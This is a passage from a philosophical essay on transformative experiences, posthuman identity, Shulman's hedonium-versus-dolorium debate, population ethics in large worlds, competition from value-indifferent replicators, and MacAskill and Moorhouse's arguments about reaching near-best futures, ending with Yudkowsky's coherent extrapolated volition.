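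Not knowing what an experience is like is a separate problem from the experience changing what a person wants. Someone who has never tasted a durian can't know what it tastes like, but eating one won't change what she wants from life. Someone who has never had a child may not know what having one is like, and having one can also change what she wants from life.

Milder versions of the second problem already occur. According to Scientific American's *Advanced Meditation Alters Consciousness and Our Basic Sense of Self*, people often reassess their careers or life goals after a meditation retreat. Suppose an ambitious surgeon comes home happier and gives up her research. Before the retreat, she would have counted this as a loss, but now she thinks she has finally understood what matters. Both judgements are sincere, and her greater happiness doesn't show which is right unless happiness is all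 that matters.

Paul suggests basing the choice on whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become, which is close to Bostrom's reason for exploring. This test works well for trying durian, where a curious person risks only an unpleasant mouthful. It is much less persuasive for a permanent change like becoming a vampire, because you would satisfy most of your curiosity in the first week and then have to live with the result for centuries.

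### Three ways to respond

One response is to trust people who have had the experience, because outsiders can badly misjudge a life they haven't led. Bostrom points out that many able-bodied people think life with paraplegia wouldn't be worth living, but most people who have become paraplegic find that theirs is.

The people who recommend a state are not a fair sample of those who tried it. Suppose 100 people begin a long retreat, 60 finish, and 54 of the finishers recommend it. Approval among finishers is 90%, but if the 40 who left would all advise against it, approval among everyone who began is only 54%. Mill's competent judges face the same problem, and they must also remember both of the experiences they compare. Someone who returned from a far larger mind to a human brain might remember little except that it was marvellous. We could trust her more if she had rated the experience at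 the time, or if people who had expected to dislike the state agreed with her.

A second response is to take small, reversible steps. Bostrom thinks we may need careful, gradual exploration to learn which parts of ourselves we would be willing to give up, though we can also learn from one another and from works of the imagination.

An invented example shows why being able to go back matters so much. Suppose one new state in ten is 5 points an hour better than ordinary life, and the other nine are 5 points worse. A woman who picks one at random and stays for 1,000 hours would lose 4,000 points on average. If she tries it for one hour and stays for the rest only if it is good, she would gain about 495 points on average, even though most of the states are bad.

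Now suppose that some of the bad states trap her for the full 1,000 hours. Trying a new state is still worthwhile if fewer than about 11% of the bad ones trap her. If she thinks that pain counts five times as much as pleasure, the limit falls to about 2%. Someone with a suffering-focused view can therefore support exploration, but she needs much stronger guarantees that she can leave a bad state.

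Being able to return to ordinary experience also doesn't help if the explorer no longer wants to. A drug might wear off by morning but leave her longing for more. Before she starts, she could name a friend who will decide whether she continues, or agree to spend a month in her ordinary state before going further. Small steps have another limit, since some good states may be reachable only after long, unrewarding effort. Few people could experience jhana as Yang and colleagues' experts do without first practicing for years.

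A third response is to decline. This is reasonable for someone with a good life who has much to lose, especially while researchers know so many safer ways to improve an ordinary day. But she is still choosing in ignorance, because she can't know what she is turning down. If others volunteer, a good compromise is to wait for their reports and decide later. She loses little by waiting if the state proves bad, and only some time if it proves good. Someone with severe pain that nothing relieves has less reason to wait.

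### Whether the same person would arrive

A person who chose a new kind of life might not survive the change, even if that life were wonderful. In his 2008 essay, Bostrom considers Joe Bloggs, who agrees that the composer Joseph Haydn has a better life than he does. It doesn't follow that Bloggs should want to turn into Haydn. If he lost all his memories, goals and habits and acquired Haydn's, it would be more natural to say that Bloggs no longer existed than that he had become Haydn.

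Bostrom replies that becoming posthuman needn't be like this, because a person could gain new abilities while keeping most of what she has. He thinks the case for survival is strongest when:

- she gains capacities without losing old ones;
- the change is gradual;
- she freely chooses each step;
- she can still use her old capacities from time to time;
- she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires;
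- she keeps many of her relationships;
- the change makes sense as part of her life story.

He adds that a small child grows into an adult with vastly greater abilities, and nobody thinks growing up is bad for the child. If a strict idea of identity implied that becoming posthuman destroys a person, it would imply the same about growing up.

Walter Glannon objects that a person couldn't remain the same person through a life of 200 years, even a healthy one, because her late self would share too few memories and plans with her early one. Bostrom answers that people can have projects lasting centuries and that better memory could keep the early and late selves connected. He also compares the change to growing up, since adults don't remember being infants either.

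The comparison with growing up is weaker as a guide to choice. Adults have brought up billions of children and know roughly how growing up turns out, but no one knows this about becoming posthuman. The comparison also doesn't show that gradual change is safe. If each of 50 steps preserved 95% of what a woman cared about, less than 8% would remain at the end. Bostrom's condition about keeping basic desires would prevent this, but applying it more strictly would put more kinds of experience out of her reach. It might rule out a state without any sense of self, for example, unless she could leave it again.

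Nicholas Agar, in *Humanity's End* (2010), argues that surviving the change wouldn't be enough to give humans a reason to become posthuman. He thinks some experiences are valuable for humans but not for other kinds of beings, and vice versa. Posthumans could therefore be right to be glad of their lives even if humans were right not to want such lives. On this view, the letter-writer's delight gives the reader no reason to become posthuman.

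Bostrom answers a similar objection by distinguishing people from plants. It makes no sense to say that a clover would be better off as a rhododendron, because a clover has no interests beyond thriving as a clover. A person can want things that no human has had, and may have reason to want more if she knew more about them. He accepts that some people would lose by changing. A man whose deepest commitment is to his wife may do badly as a posthuman if she most wants him to stay human.

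Agar's view is most plausible for goods that depend on human life, such as a marriage between equals or running a marathon. It is less plausible for valence. The woman with the burning arm would want relief whether or not it was a properly human good. Likewise, if a posthuman feels joy, it is hard to see why that joy would be good only by posthuman standards.

How much the dispute matters depends on what someone wants. A person deciding for herself needs to know whether she will be there to benefit, but someone who wants the future to contain better experience could be satisfied if new beings had it instead. This doesn't justify replacing the people who already exist. Bostrom says it would be wrong to kill everyone painlessly and put similar people in their place.

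### A higher form or only a strange one

It is easy to establish that an experience is strange. Nearly all of Lyons and colleagues' volunteers said psilocybin produced the most unusual state they had known. In *The phenomenology of psilocybin's experience mediates subsequent persistent psychological effects*, only 13 of 39 people placed their psilocybin experience among the five most meaningful of their lives. The two groups differed, and some people in the second had taken the drug before, but how unusual an experience is and how meaningful it is are clearly different measures.

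Researchers would need evidence beyond people's amazement to show that a state is a new kind of experience. They could test whether people in that state can tell apart things they previously couldn't, as someone with a new sense should. They could also ask people to compare the state with familiar experiences, and see whether it falls in an empty part of a map that places similar experiences close together.

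To show that it is also better, researchers would have to name the standard beforehand. If the standard is valence, jhana experts could rate their bliss against the best ordinary moments of their lives, much as people compared their strongest pleasures in the intensity survey. Later, in their ordinary state, they could say whether they would give up something they valued to have it again. A "yes" would be stronger evidence if they felt no craving, because people can badly want a drug they don't enjoy. The evidence would be stronger still if people with no knowledge of Buddhism agreed, and if researchers also counted those who had tried to reach the state and given up.

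Psilocybin produces strange experiences, but its lasting benefits don't show that the experiences themselves are better than ordinary ones. The early jhanas are more promising because expert meditators describe them as blissful and can enter them repeatedly, but nobody seems to have compared them with the best moments of those meditators' ordinary lives.

Some states that meditators prize may fail for a different reason, which is that they involve no experience at all. *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation* studied three men, with between 9,000 and 35,000 hours of practice, who said they could direct their meditation towards a state in which consciousness stops. If their description is right, that state can't be a higher form of experience. It could still be worth entering for how the person feels afterwards, as dreamless sleep is.

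## Using resources to produce as much good experience as possible

A few volunteers are enough to explore a new kind of experience, but spreading the best experiences widely would take matter and energy. Energy used for one mind can't be used for another.

### Why adding up pleasure leads to hedonium

Someone who accepts both hedonism and the total view should use energy in whatever way adds the most pleasure, minus any pain. She should keep concert halls and elephants only if nothing else would produce more pleasure with the energy they need. If one arrangement of matter yields more pleasure per joule than any other, she should convert all the matter within reach into that arrangement.

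Carl Shulman named this arrangement hedonium in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), a post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium. He defined it as computing hardware optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. Its opposite, dolorium, produces the most pain. Some writers call hedonium "utilitronium", but according to EA Forum's *Hedonium*, that word can also cover whatever a person thinks is ultimately valuable. On the preference view, utilitronium might be a galaxy of minds with easily satisfied desires, such as a desire for there to be fourteen stars.

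In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) points out that classical utilitarians devised their theory for legislators, who could change only laws and institutions. With advanced technology, people could apply the same reasoning to matter itself. They might then seem obliged to launch self-copying probes that spread bliss through the galaxy and beyond at nearly the speed of light, until the expansion of the universe put the rest out of reach. Anyone who counts future pleasure as much as present pleasure can't dismiss the project just because it is thousands of years away.

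If experience depends on computation, physics limits how much experience a joule of energy can produce. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a paper on why we see no alien civilisations, explain that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of empty space, it can erase a hundred times as many. Computers that avoid erasing information could avoid most of this energy use, but they would still need some energy to correct errors and clear memory. Nobody knows how many bits a computer would have to erase to produce a second of bliss, so we can't convert this limit into an amount of pleasure.

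### The case for equal efficiency

Life on Earth produces very little pleasure or pain compared with what the Sun's energy might support. The planet catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and only a tiny part of that powers nervous systems. Shulman argues that efficient computers could run copies of those nervous systems on much less energy, and that engineers could then streamline the software to produce as much feeling as possible. If a civilisation spent even a modest share of a galaxy's resources on hedonium or dolorium, ordinary humans and animals would account for very little of the total pleasure or pain.

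By default, Shulman expects hedonium to yield as much pleasure per joule as dolorium yields pain. If a feeling has to connect with memory, decisions and conscious reflection, pleasure needs those connections as much as pain does.

Animals' worst pains may be stronger than their best pleasures, but Shulman doesn't count this as evidence against his view, because the evolutionary reasons for the imbalance wouldn't apply to hedonium. If H equals D, the total is positive as long as the future contains moderately more hedonium than dolorium, and Shulman thinks even weak benevolence could bring that about.

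His argument removes one reason to expect pain to take fewer resources to produce than pleasure, but it is weaker evidence that the two take equal amounts. Pleasure and pain depend on different parts of the human brain, and they might need different mechanisms in a computer too.

### Whether the units mean anything

Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman, objects that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He compares asking which of the two is more energy-efficient to asking the same about fear and pride. We could call a unit of fear a "fearon" and a unit of pride a "pridon", but we can't say which takes more energy to produce until someone explains what counts as one of each.

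One proposed measure counts just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in a feeling that someone can detect. Knutsson thinks this could mislead, because a machine might register a million tiny steps of pain and still suffer less than a person with a broken leg who could distinguish only a hundred. It would help if Moen is right that pleasure and pain lie on one dimension, but that dimension would also need a true zero and equal steps on both sides of it. Researchers struggle to establish equal steps even for human pain.

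Shulman says the symmetry seems to hold if we judge by people's choices and the number of neuron-equivalents involved. Knutsson asks how the choices of present-day humans or animals could show what future hardware would need. Counting neurons doesn't settle the question either, because we would first have to know which pleasures and pains are equal in size.

Knutsson also distinguishes the total amount of pleasure from its intensity. Hedonium produces the most pleasure per joule, but it could consist of a huge number of faint pleasures if each took little enough energy. H could therefore equal D even if the worst possible pain were far more intense than the best possible pleasure. And because H and D leave out the resources needed to develop and build the hardware, dolorium could require fewer resources overall than hedonium even if both ran equally efficiently.

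Shulman may still be right, but nobody can test his claim, or the claim that pain takes fewer resources to produce than pleasure, without defining the units.

### Whether pain is easier to produce

A commenter on Shulman's post, Gwern, argued that pain should take fewer resources to produce than pleasure. Gwern's reasons were that far more states of a body are deadly than healthy, and that stimulating a few nerves is enough to cause horrific pain, while pleasure is hard to induce.

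Shulman answered that evolution explains both facts. Animals evolved to feel pain when their bodies malfunction, which can happen in many ways. Heat or pressure at one spot is also a reliable sign of damage, so a fairly direct link from certain nerves to pain is useful. Good outcomes are harder for a body to identify, and the links to pleasure are less direct, but engineers needn't copy either arrangement.

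A later comment raises the question of whether the minds are isolated from the world or connected to it. If a mind has accurate information and is happy only when the world is going well, making it happy requires putting the world in order, which takes more work than leaving it in chaos. Shulman's symmetry is therefore most plausible for minds cut off from the world, or whose bliss isn't about anything. Someone who values only pleasures founded on true beliefs should expect good experience to take more resources to produce.

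### Whether the best pleasure matches the worst suffering

Magnus Vinding also replies to Shulman in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. He doubts that the best possible pleasure is as intense as the worst possible suffering. If the Epicureans are right, pleasure reaches its limit when nothing disturbs a person, so engineering could not increase it further.

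He cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who reports very intense bliss from jhana and drugs but denies that pleasure is anything positive. Thisdell's view deserves some weight because he has experienced these states. But many other people describe the same states as wonderful, so introspection doesn't settle whether pleasure is positive.

Vinding also questions why symmetry should be the default. Philosophers' views range from symmetry to the claim that suffering has no positive counterpart, so Vinding argues that someone unsure which is right should lean towards pain being the more extreme. This is a reasonable challenge to Shulman's starting point, but the number of philosophers who hold a view is little evidence of what future hardware could do.

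Vinding's main objection is moral. Even if pleasure and pain could be equally intense, it wouldn't follow that pleasure can make up for pain. Shulman imagines pleasures so intense that experiencing them along with great pains would be "satisfying on balance". Vinding replies that some beings in agony would say nothing could compensate for it, and that calling the combination satisfying overrides their judgement. Not creating a happy being doesn't override anyone's judgement, because no one exists to miss the happiness.

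Shulman could answer that a being in bliss might be just as sure that its bliss was worth any sacrifice. In the comments, he suggests that someone who had experienced both extremes would probably give less priority to preventing suffering. He may be right, but no one has had pleasures as intense as those he imagines, so this is still a guess.

### How much hedonium would outweigh dolorium

Knutsson recommends keeping the question of what pain costs to produce separate from the question of how much it matters. Let w be the number of units of pleasure needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. The total is positive only if:

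energy spent on hedonium ÷ energy spent on dolorium > w × D ÷ H

The table shows the ratio of hedonium to dolorium at which the total is exactly zero.

| Weight on suffering (w) | Equal efficiency | Pain ten times as efficient | Pleasure ten times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

If a unit of energy can produce as much pleasure as suffering, and the two count equally, the total is positive when more than half the energy goes to hedonium. If suffering counts a thousand times as much, the total is positive only when less than about 0.1% of the energy goes to dolorium. That limit falls to about 0.01% if a unit of energy also produces ten times as much suffering as pleasure. For someone who thinks no amount of pleasure can outweigh extreme suffering, no ratio of hedonium to dolorium is high enough to make the total positive.

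The same calculation applies to risks. Suppose a plan to settle the galaxy has a 99% chance of filling it with hedonium and a 1% chance of filling it with dolorium. If efficiencies are equal and a galaxy of hedonium is worth 1, the plan's expected value is 0.98 when w is 1, 0.89 when w is 10 and about −9 when w is 1,000. People who agree on every fact about the plan could therefore disagree about whether to go ahead because they use different values of w.

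Two people could also oppose the plan for different reasons. One gives pleasure and pain equal weight but thinks the same resources can produce a thousand times as much pain as pleasure. The other thinks the same resources can produce as much of either but gives pain a thousand times the weight. They would make the same choices, but only the first might change her mind after learning more about the hardware.

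### A few intense minds or many mild ones

Hedonium could consist of a few ecstatic minds or a vast number of mildly contented ones. Which is better on the total view depends on how quickly the resources needed to sustain a mind increase with its well-being. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, think it plausible that a mind twice as happy needs more than twice the resources.

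Suppose a mind uses 100 units of energy plus the square of its well-being. A designer with 20,200 units could make 200 mildly happy minds, 101 happy ones or 2 ecstatic ones. The rows show how the three options score under each view.

| | 200 mild minds | 101 happy minds | 2 ecstatic minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being of each | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Cost of each | 101 | 200 | 10,100 |
| Total view | 200 | 1,010 | 200 |
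| Average view | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Critical-level view | −3,800 | −1,010 | 160 |
| Prioritarian view | 200 | 319 | 20 |
| Rank-discounted view | 10 | 100 | 190 |

The average view ranks populations by their average well-being. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount, here 20, from each mind's well-being before adding up the results, so adding a mind below that level makes things worse. On a prioritarian view, an extra unit of well-being counts for less the happier a mind already is. The table represents this by adding the square roots of each mind's well-being. A rank-discounted view gives the most weight to the worst-off mind and reduces the weight for each one above it, here by 10% each time.

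The total view favours the happy minds because running a large population takes many resources, and so does making minds ecstatic. If the resources needed to run a mind, whatever its well-being, fell from 100 units to 1, the best choice would be 10,100 minds with a well-being of 1. Hedonium might then feel only mildly pleasant. This resembles what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population whose lives are barely good would be better.

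If each mind required a fixed amount of energy plus an amount proportional to its well-being, the designer should instead put all her energy into one enormously happy mind, so that she spends the fixed amount only once. It may be unclear whether a block of hedonium is one mind or a million. The number matters on the average view, but not on the total view if the amount of pleasure is the same.

### When the world is already large

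On the average view, the better choice changes once we include minds that the designer's choice doesn't affect. Suppose 23 other minds exist whatever she does, each with a well-being of 0. The average is then 8 with the 2 ecstatic minds and about 8.1 with the 101 happy minds, so creating the happy minds is now better on the average view, as it is on the total view.

Tarsney and Thomas prove a general version of this result. As the unaffected population grows, the average view converges on a critical-level view whose critical level is that population's average well-being. Variable-value views, on which each extra life adds less value as a population grows, do the same. Several egalitarian views converge on prioritarian ones.

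The unaffected population may be very large. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. Even if each counts for less because of its smaller brain and shorter life, together they equal about 2.3 × 10¹³ present-day humans, thousands of times the number alive now.

In one example, people can either add 10¹⁷ good lives or modestly improve the lives of the current ten billion people. If nobody else exists, the first option is about twice as valuable as the second on the average view. If there are also 10²⁰ unaffected beings with a well-being of zero, the first is about 40 million times as valuable, which is almost exactly the ratio on the critical-level view.

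The agreement can have bad implications. If the unaffected animals mostly have bad lives, the average view can favour adding many bad lives, provided they are less bad than the animals' lives. Hedonium might also contain so many minds that Earth's past animals would hardly affect the average. Tarsney and Thomas cite Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation that settled the stars could support at least 10⁵² simulated human lives. At that scale, the average view would again favour fewer, more intense minds, unless the universe also contained enormous populations elsewhere.

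The rank-discounted view in the table never converges on an ordinary sum. In a large world, it can rank a tiny benefit for someone worse off above an astronomical benefit for someone slightly better off. It can also imply that adding people with excellent lives makes the world worse, if enough people with slightly better lives already exist. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and say it seems crazy to them.

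### Pearce's compromise

Few people want to become hedonium. Pearce thinks one reason is that they expect to lose themselves, though he notes that people rarely complain that an orgasm makes them lose their sense of identity or lasts too long. As a compromise, he suggests that people and their descendants could keep living rich lives on gradients of bliss while probes turned matter outside their civilisation into hedonium. He expects most objectors to care no more about that matter than about a rock on the far side of the Moon.

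If the protected region used a billionth of the available resources and produced no pleasure, supporters of the total view would lose only a billionth of the possible total. But a strict total utilitarian who controlled everything would have no reason to accept even that loss, because a billionth of the total could include far more bliss than there has been in human history. She would accept it only if she needed other people's cooperation or doubted her own view. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation unsure of its values might allow for alternatives, especially if it couldn't renegotiate its plan once the probes had left.

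The compromise offers less to people who value variety, knowledge or contact with reality. They might want distant galaxies to contain rich lives too, but only the protected region would. People with a suffering-focused view would gain little from the hedonium and would worry that faulty probes might make dolorium instead. If one probe in a thousand did, and suffering counted a thousand times as much as pleasure, the harm would slightly outweigh all the good.

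### Competition from replicators

All these plans assume that people who care about experience will control the resources. *The Universal Plot* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2017) expresses the fear that they will lose out to "pure replicators", intelligences that don't care how they or anyone else feels and put everything into surviving and copying themselves. Pure replicators would have an advantage because a group that also spends energy on happiness has less left for growth.

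Even a small difference in growth rate compounds. Suppose hedonists and replicators each begin with half of all settlements. In each round of expansion, the replicators turn every settlement into two, while the hedonists use some of their energy for bliss and so turn each settlement into only 1.9 on average. After 50 rounds, the hedonists hold about 7% of the settlements.

Hedonists could avoid this by delaying the bliss until the expansion is over. *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (Carlsmith, 2025) discusses Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", that people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain power and then use the power differently. If the assumption holds, hedonists who wait would keep their half.

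Carlsmith thinks it may well fail. He imagines "locusts" whose only goal is to consume resources and grow as fast as possible. They might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1% sooner. Hedonists couldn't copy them without destroying the resources they hoped to turn into bliss. Groups that want to save resources for later can agree to slow down, but locusts have no reason to join such an agreement.

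The danger from locusts would depend partly on how easy a galaxy is to defend, which nobody knows. One remedy is to stop anyone from creating locusts or letting them grow powerful. Carlsmith warns that this much control could lead to tyranny or stagnation, but he thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control.

A world of replicators might still contain feelings, because feelings might be useful. Gómez-Emilsson argues that replicators would use whatever processes information most efficiently. They would fill the universe with bliss if only pleasure gave them an advantage, or with agony if only pain did, without caring about either. He thinks it more likely that both would be useful for some tasks, but fully optimised minds might not need experience at all.

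Pearce expects selection to work against constant bliss, but he thinks minds that run on gradients of bliss could compete. Vinding is less hopeful because overwhelming pain seems to have helped animals survive and might do the same for future beings in a competitive world. The history of life supports Vinding's view, but evolution could only modify existing brains, so anything like Pearce's design may never have been subject to selection.

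### Threats of suffering

Hedonic Treader, a commenter on Shulman's post, argued that futures with a lot of hedonium are also more likely to contain a lot of dolorium. If a powerful group wants to fill galaxies with bliss, a rival can threaten to produce extreme torture unless the group hands over some of its resources. Nobody gains by making such a threat if nobody powerful cares about pleasure and pain.

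The more weight the group gives to suffering, the more its rival can demand, so the people most anxious to prevent suffering may be the easiest to extort. If pleasure and pain are equally efficient and equally important, the group should give up at most one joule of hedonium to prevent one joule of dolorium. If suffering counts a thousand times as much as pleasure, the group should be willing to give up to a thousand joules.

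Another commenter asked whether threats of extreme torture would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. They might be, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, as a promise does. For the same reason, much of the threatened torture might never happen. The hedonists could also discourage threats by committing never to give in. But if a rival doubted them and made a threat anyway, they would have to break that commitment or risk the torture happening.

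## Weighing the aim against other goals for the long run

People who want to fill the future with good experience have to share it with people who want something else. Some care most about humanity's survival. Others want beings to get what they wish for, or to have knowledge and friendship. Still others want humanity to think for much longer before it commits to any goal. Nearly all of them would welcome a better treatment for chronic pain, but they would disagree much more about what to do with a galaxy.

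### Survival

Extinction would end any chance of better human experience, so someone who holds this aim has good reason to help prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics. She may still disagree about where the next dollar should go with people who put survival first. According to Brobin's (2026) *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill opens the series by arguing that improving the futures in which humanity survives could be worth about as much as ensuring survival.

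The argument multiplies the chance that humanity survives by the value of the future if it does, as a share of the best feasible future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, gives an example in which the chance of survival is 80% and the value is 10%, so the product is 8%. Making survival certain would raise the product to 10%, while doubling the value of the future if humanity survives would raise it to 16%. MacAskill himself estimates that value at 5% to 10%, up from less than 1% in an earlier book.

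These figures are guesses, and a gap can be large without anyone knowing how to close it. A project that raised the chance of survival from 80% to 81% would add 0.1 percentage points to the product. One that raised quality from 10% to 10.1% would add only 0.08, so at the same cost the first project would be better.

The two goals conflict if survival would lead to more bad experience than good. The figure for quality would then be negative, so a higher chance of survival would lower the product. Someone with a suffering-focused view is more likely to expect this, and may prefer to work on preventing the worst futures rather than on survival in general.

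In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the EA Forum, Moorhouse contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with people who would welcome very different successors. Someone who cares only about experience should welcome successors who feel better than humans do. But if the successors felt nothing, she would think a universe containing only them no better than an empty one, even if they discovered a great deal of mathematics.

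### Satisfied wishes and rich lives

The three accounts of well-being mostly agree about how to help people today, but not about which minds to design. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) shows how much this could matter by describing two possible futures. One is full of "happiness machines", beings that live in bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective-list view, this future might lack almost everything of value. In the other, people strive, achieve, understand, enjoy beauty and care for one another. If only experience matters, this future might waste resources that could have supported far more bliss.

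Suppose the same energy can support either one rich life with 40 points of pleasure a day or a group of happiness machines with 4,000 points a day in total. A hedonist who adds up pleasure would conclude that using the energy for the rich life wastes 99% of its potential value. An objective-list theorist who counts pleasure as one good among several needn't think the machines worthless. How strongly she objects to them depends on whether she thinks pleasure keeps its value without friendship and knowledge.

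Asking the inhabitants wouldn't settle which future is better, because the machines would feel wonderful and the people with rich lives would probably be glad to have those lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a future could lose most of its potential value without anyone in it being discontented.

The preference view differs from hedonism most over people who already exist. Forethought notes that people might refuse to turn themselves into machines for producing pleasure, even if pleasure is all that makes a life go well. On the preference view, their refusal matters in itself. Someone who cares only about experience can object to forcing them because it would make them miserable, but this objection is weak if the misery is brief and the bliss lasts for centuries. If she still thinks forcing them would be wrong, she has a goal besides better experience.

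### Why the best futures might be a narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best one humanity could feasibly reach. By their definition, a future falls short of this if it would be right to give it up for a coin toss between that best future and extinction.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in the solar system, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. They argue that on most plausible moral views, people should agree to stake this world on a coin toss, though most would surely refuse.

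One reason is that, on the total view, twice the resources can produce about twice the value. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

Their other reason is that a few uses of resources may be worth far more than the rest. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations are heavy-tailed, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think the value of experiences is too. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. Dostoevsky said much the same about a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that both men were probably exaggerating. They also cite the small survey in which people compared their two most intense experiences.

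This is weak evidence because it concerns the high points of human lives, while the argument depends on a claim about value per unit of energy across all possible minds. But even a modest chance of a heavy tail greatly raises the expected value of the best use of energy. If there is a 10% chance that the best use is a thousand times as good as a typical one, and a 90% chance that it is only twice as good, its expected value is about 100 times that of a typical use.

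One could try to avoid the conclusion by holding that value has a ceiling, so that a very good future leaves little room for improvement. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most such views are still demanding. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, value rises almost in proportion to resources, so doubling humanity's resources would nearly double the value it adds.

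The result is different if the limit applies to humanity's own contribution. Suppose a view adds up good and bad separately, with equal limits on each, and one star system of happy people gets more than halfway to the limit on good. One star system of misery would then get more than halfway to the limit on bad. Even if a civilisation filled every other reachable star system with happy people, it would fall short of a mostly great future.

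A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling is easier to satisfy, but it has a strange implication. A million galaxies of joy and a million galaxies of equally intense misery would cancel out, so adding one happy star system would turn a worthless future into a mostly great one.

The argument shows that people who care about scale, or about every pocket of misery, should expect most futures to fall far short of the best, but not that they should hold such views. Someone sure that it would be wrong to stake the common-sense utopia on a coin toss could take this as evidence against the total view. Moorhouse also warns in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that a low score can mislead. A future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value could still contain real joy and be far better than the present.

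Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small, distant island. One participant in the thread would rather improve the ship, so that society reliably improves, because even people who steer for the island will probably miss it. This is good advice for anyone trying to relieve severe pain, because doing so makes the future better whatever the best future turns out to be. It is less persuasive on the total view, where a slim chance of the best future could be worth more than many reliable small gains.

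### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest scoring a future from 0 to 1 on several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and multiplying the scores. They use this to show how one flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future.

| Scores on five factors | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All five at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Four at 0.9 and one at 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
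| All five at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

If a future's value is the product of its scores on five factors, one that does very well on four and terribly on the fifth is worth about as much as one that is mediocre on all five. If each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, the average value is (1/2)^5, or 1/32. According to Forethought, a future that beats 99.9% of the others has a value of about 0.48, while one that beats 75% has a value of only 0.034. Only about 1.5% of these random futures reach 0.24, half the value of the one that beats 99.9%.

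Under the model, the most valuable work is on whatever is going worst. Raising the score of 0.05 to 0.1 would double the value of the future, while raising one of the others from 0.9 to 0.95 would add less than 6%. So if the future is likely to be free and diverse but joyless, better experience is the most urgent goal. If it is likely to be blissful but tyrannical, someone who values freedom should work on freedom instead. A hedonist can use the model too, with factors such as the number of minds, the length of their lives and the intensity of their pleasures.

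Multiplying suits some flaws better than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe people whose lives go well apart from chronic pain or severe depression. Their well-being may be closer to an average person's than to that of someone without the problem. This is plausible for the woman with the burning arm, but it is less plausible that a happy society with little art would lose nearly all its value.

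The result also depends on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society that gets one thing right may be more likely to get others right. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same score, the product averages 1/6, about five times as high as 1/32.

A more serious criticism is that the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. It multiplies scores between 0 and 1, so it can't give a future a negative value, even though a galaxy of tormented minds would be worse than an empty one. Moorhouse says in the thread that he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep the argument focused, not because they think these futures are very unlikely or not worth attention.

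Including negative scores can reverse the model's implications. Suppose four factors score 0.9 but experience scores −0.5, because most minds suffer. The product is −0.33, and making this civilisation larger or longer-lasting would make it worse. The formula also needs further rules for negative scores, because two of them multiply to a positive number, so a future with two disasters would count as a success.

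### A safe future or a gamble on the best

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two plans, one of which risks a terrible future. The safe plan has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The table uses the values they give for three utilitarian views, with extinction at 0. A near-best future counts as the best possible, at 1, and dystopia counts as the worst possible.

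| Limits on value | Common-sense utopia | Worst future | Safe plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| On both good and bad | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| On good only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

People who agree on every probability can therefore disagree completely about the plans. Someone who gives each view a one-third chance of being right could average the results, getting 0.53 for the safe plan and about −333 for the ambitious one. But averaging this way assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill call that choice arbitrary, and one of the other methods they consider strongly favours the ambitious plan.

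### What people would want on reflection

People could try to work out what goal they would choose for the future if they were wiser, instead of choosing one now. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this as the task for an extremely powerful AI, which would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. For example, suppose Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should realise that he would want box B if he knew the facts.

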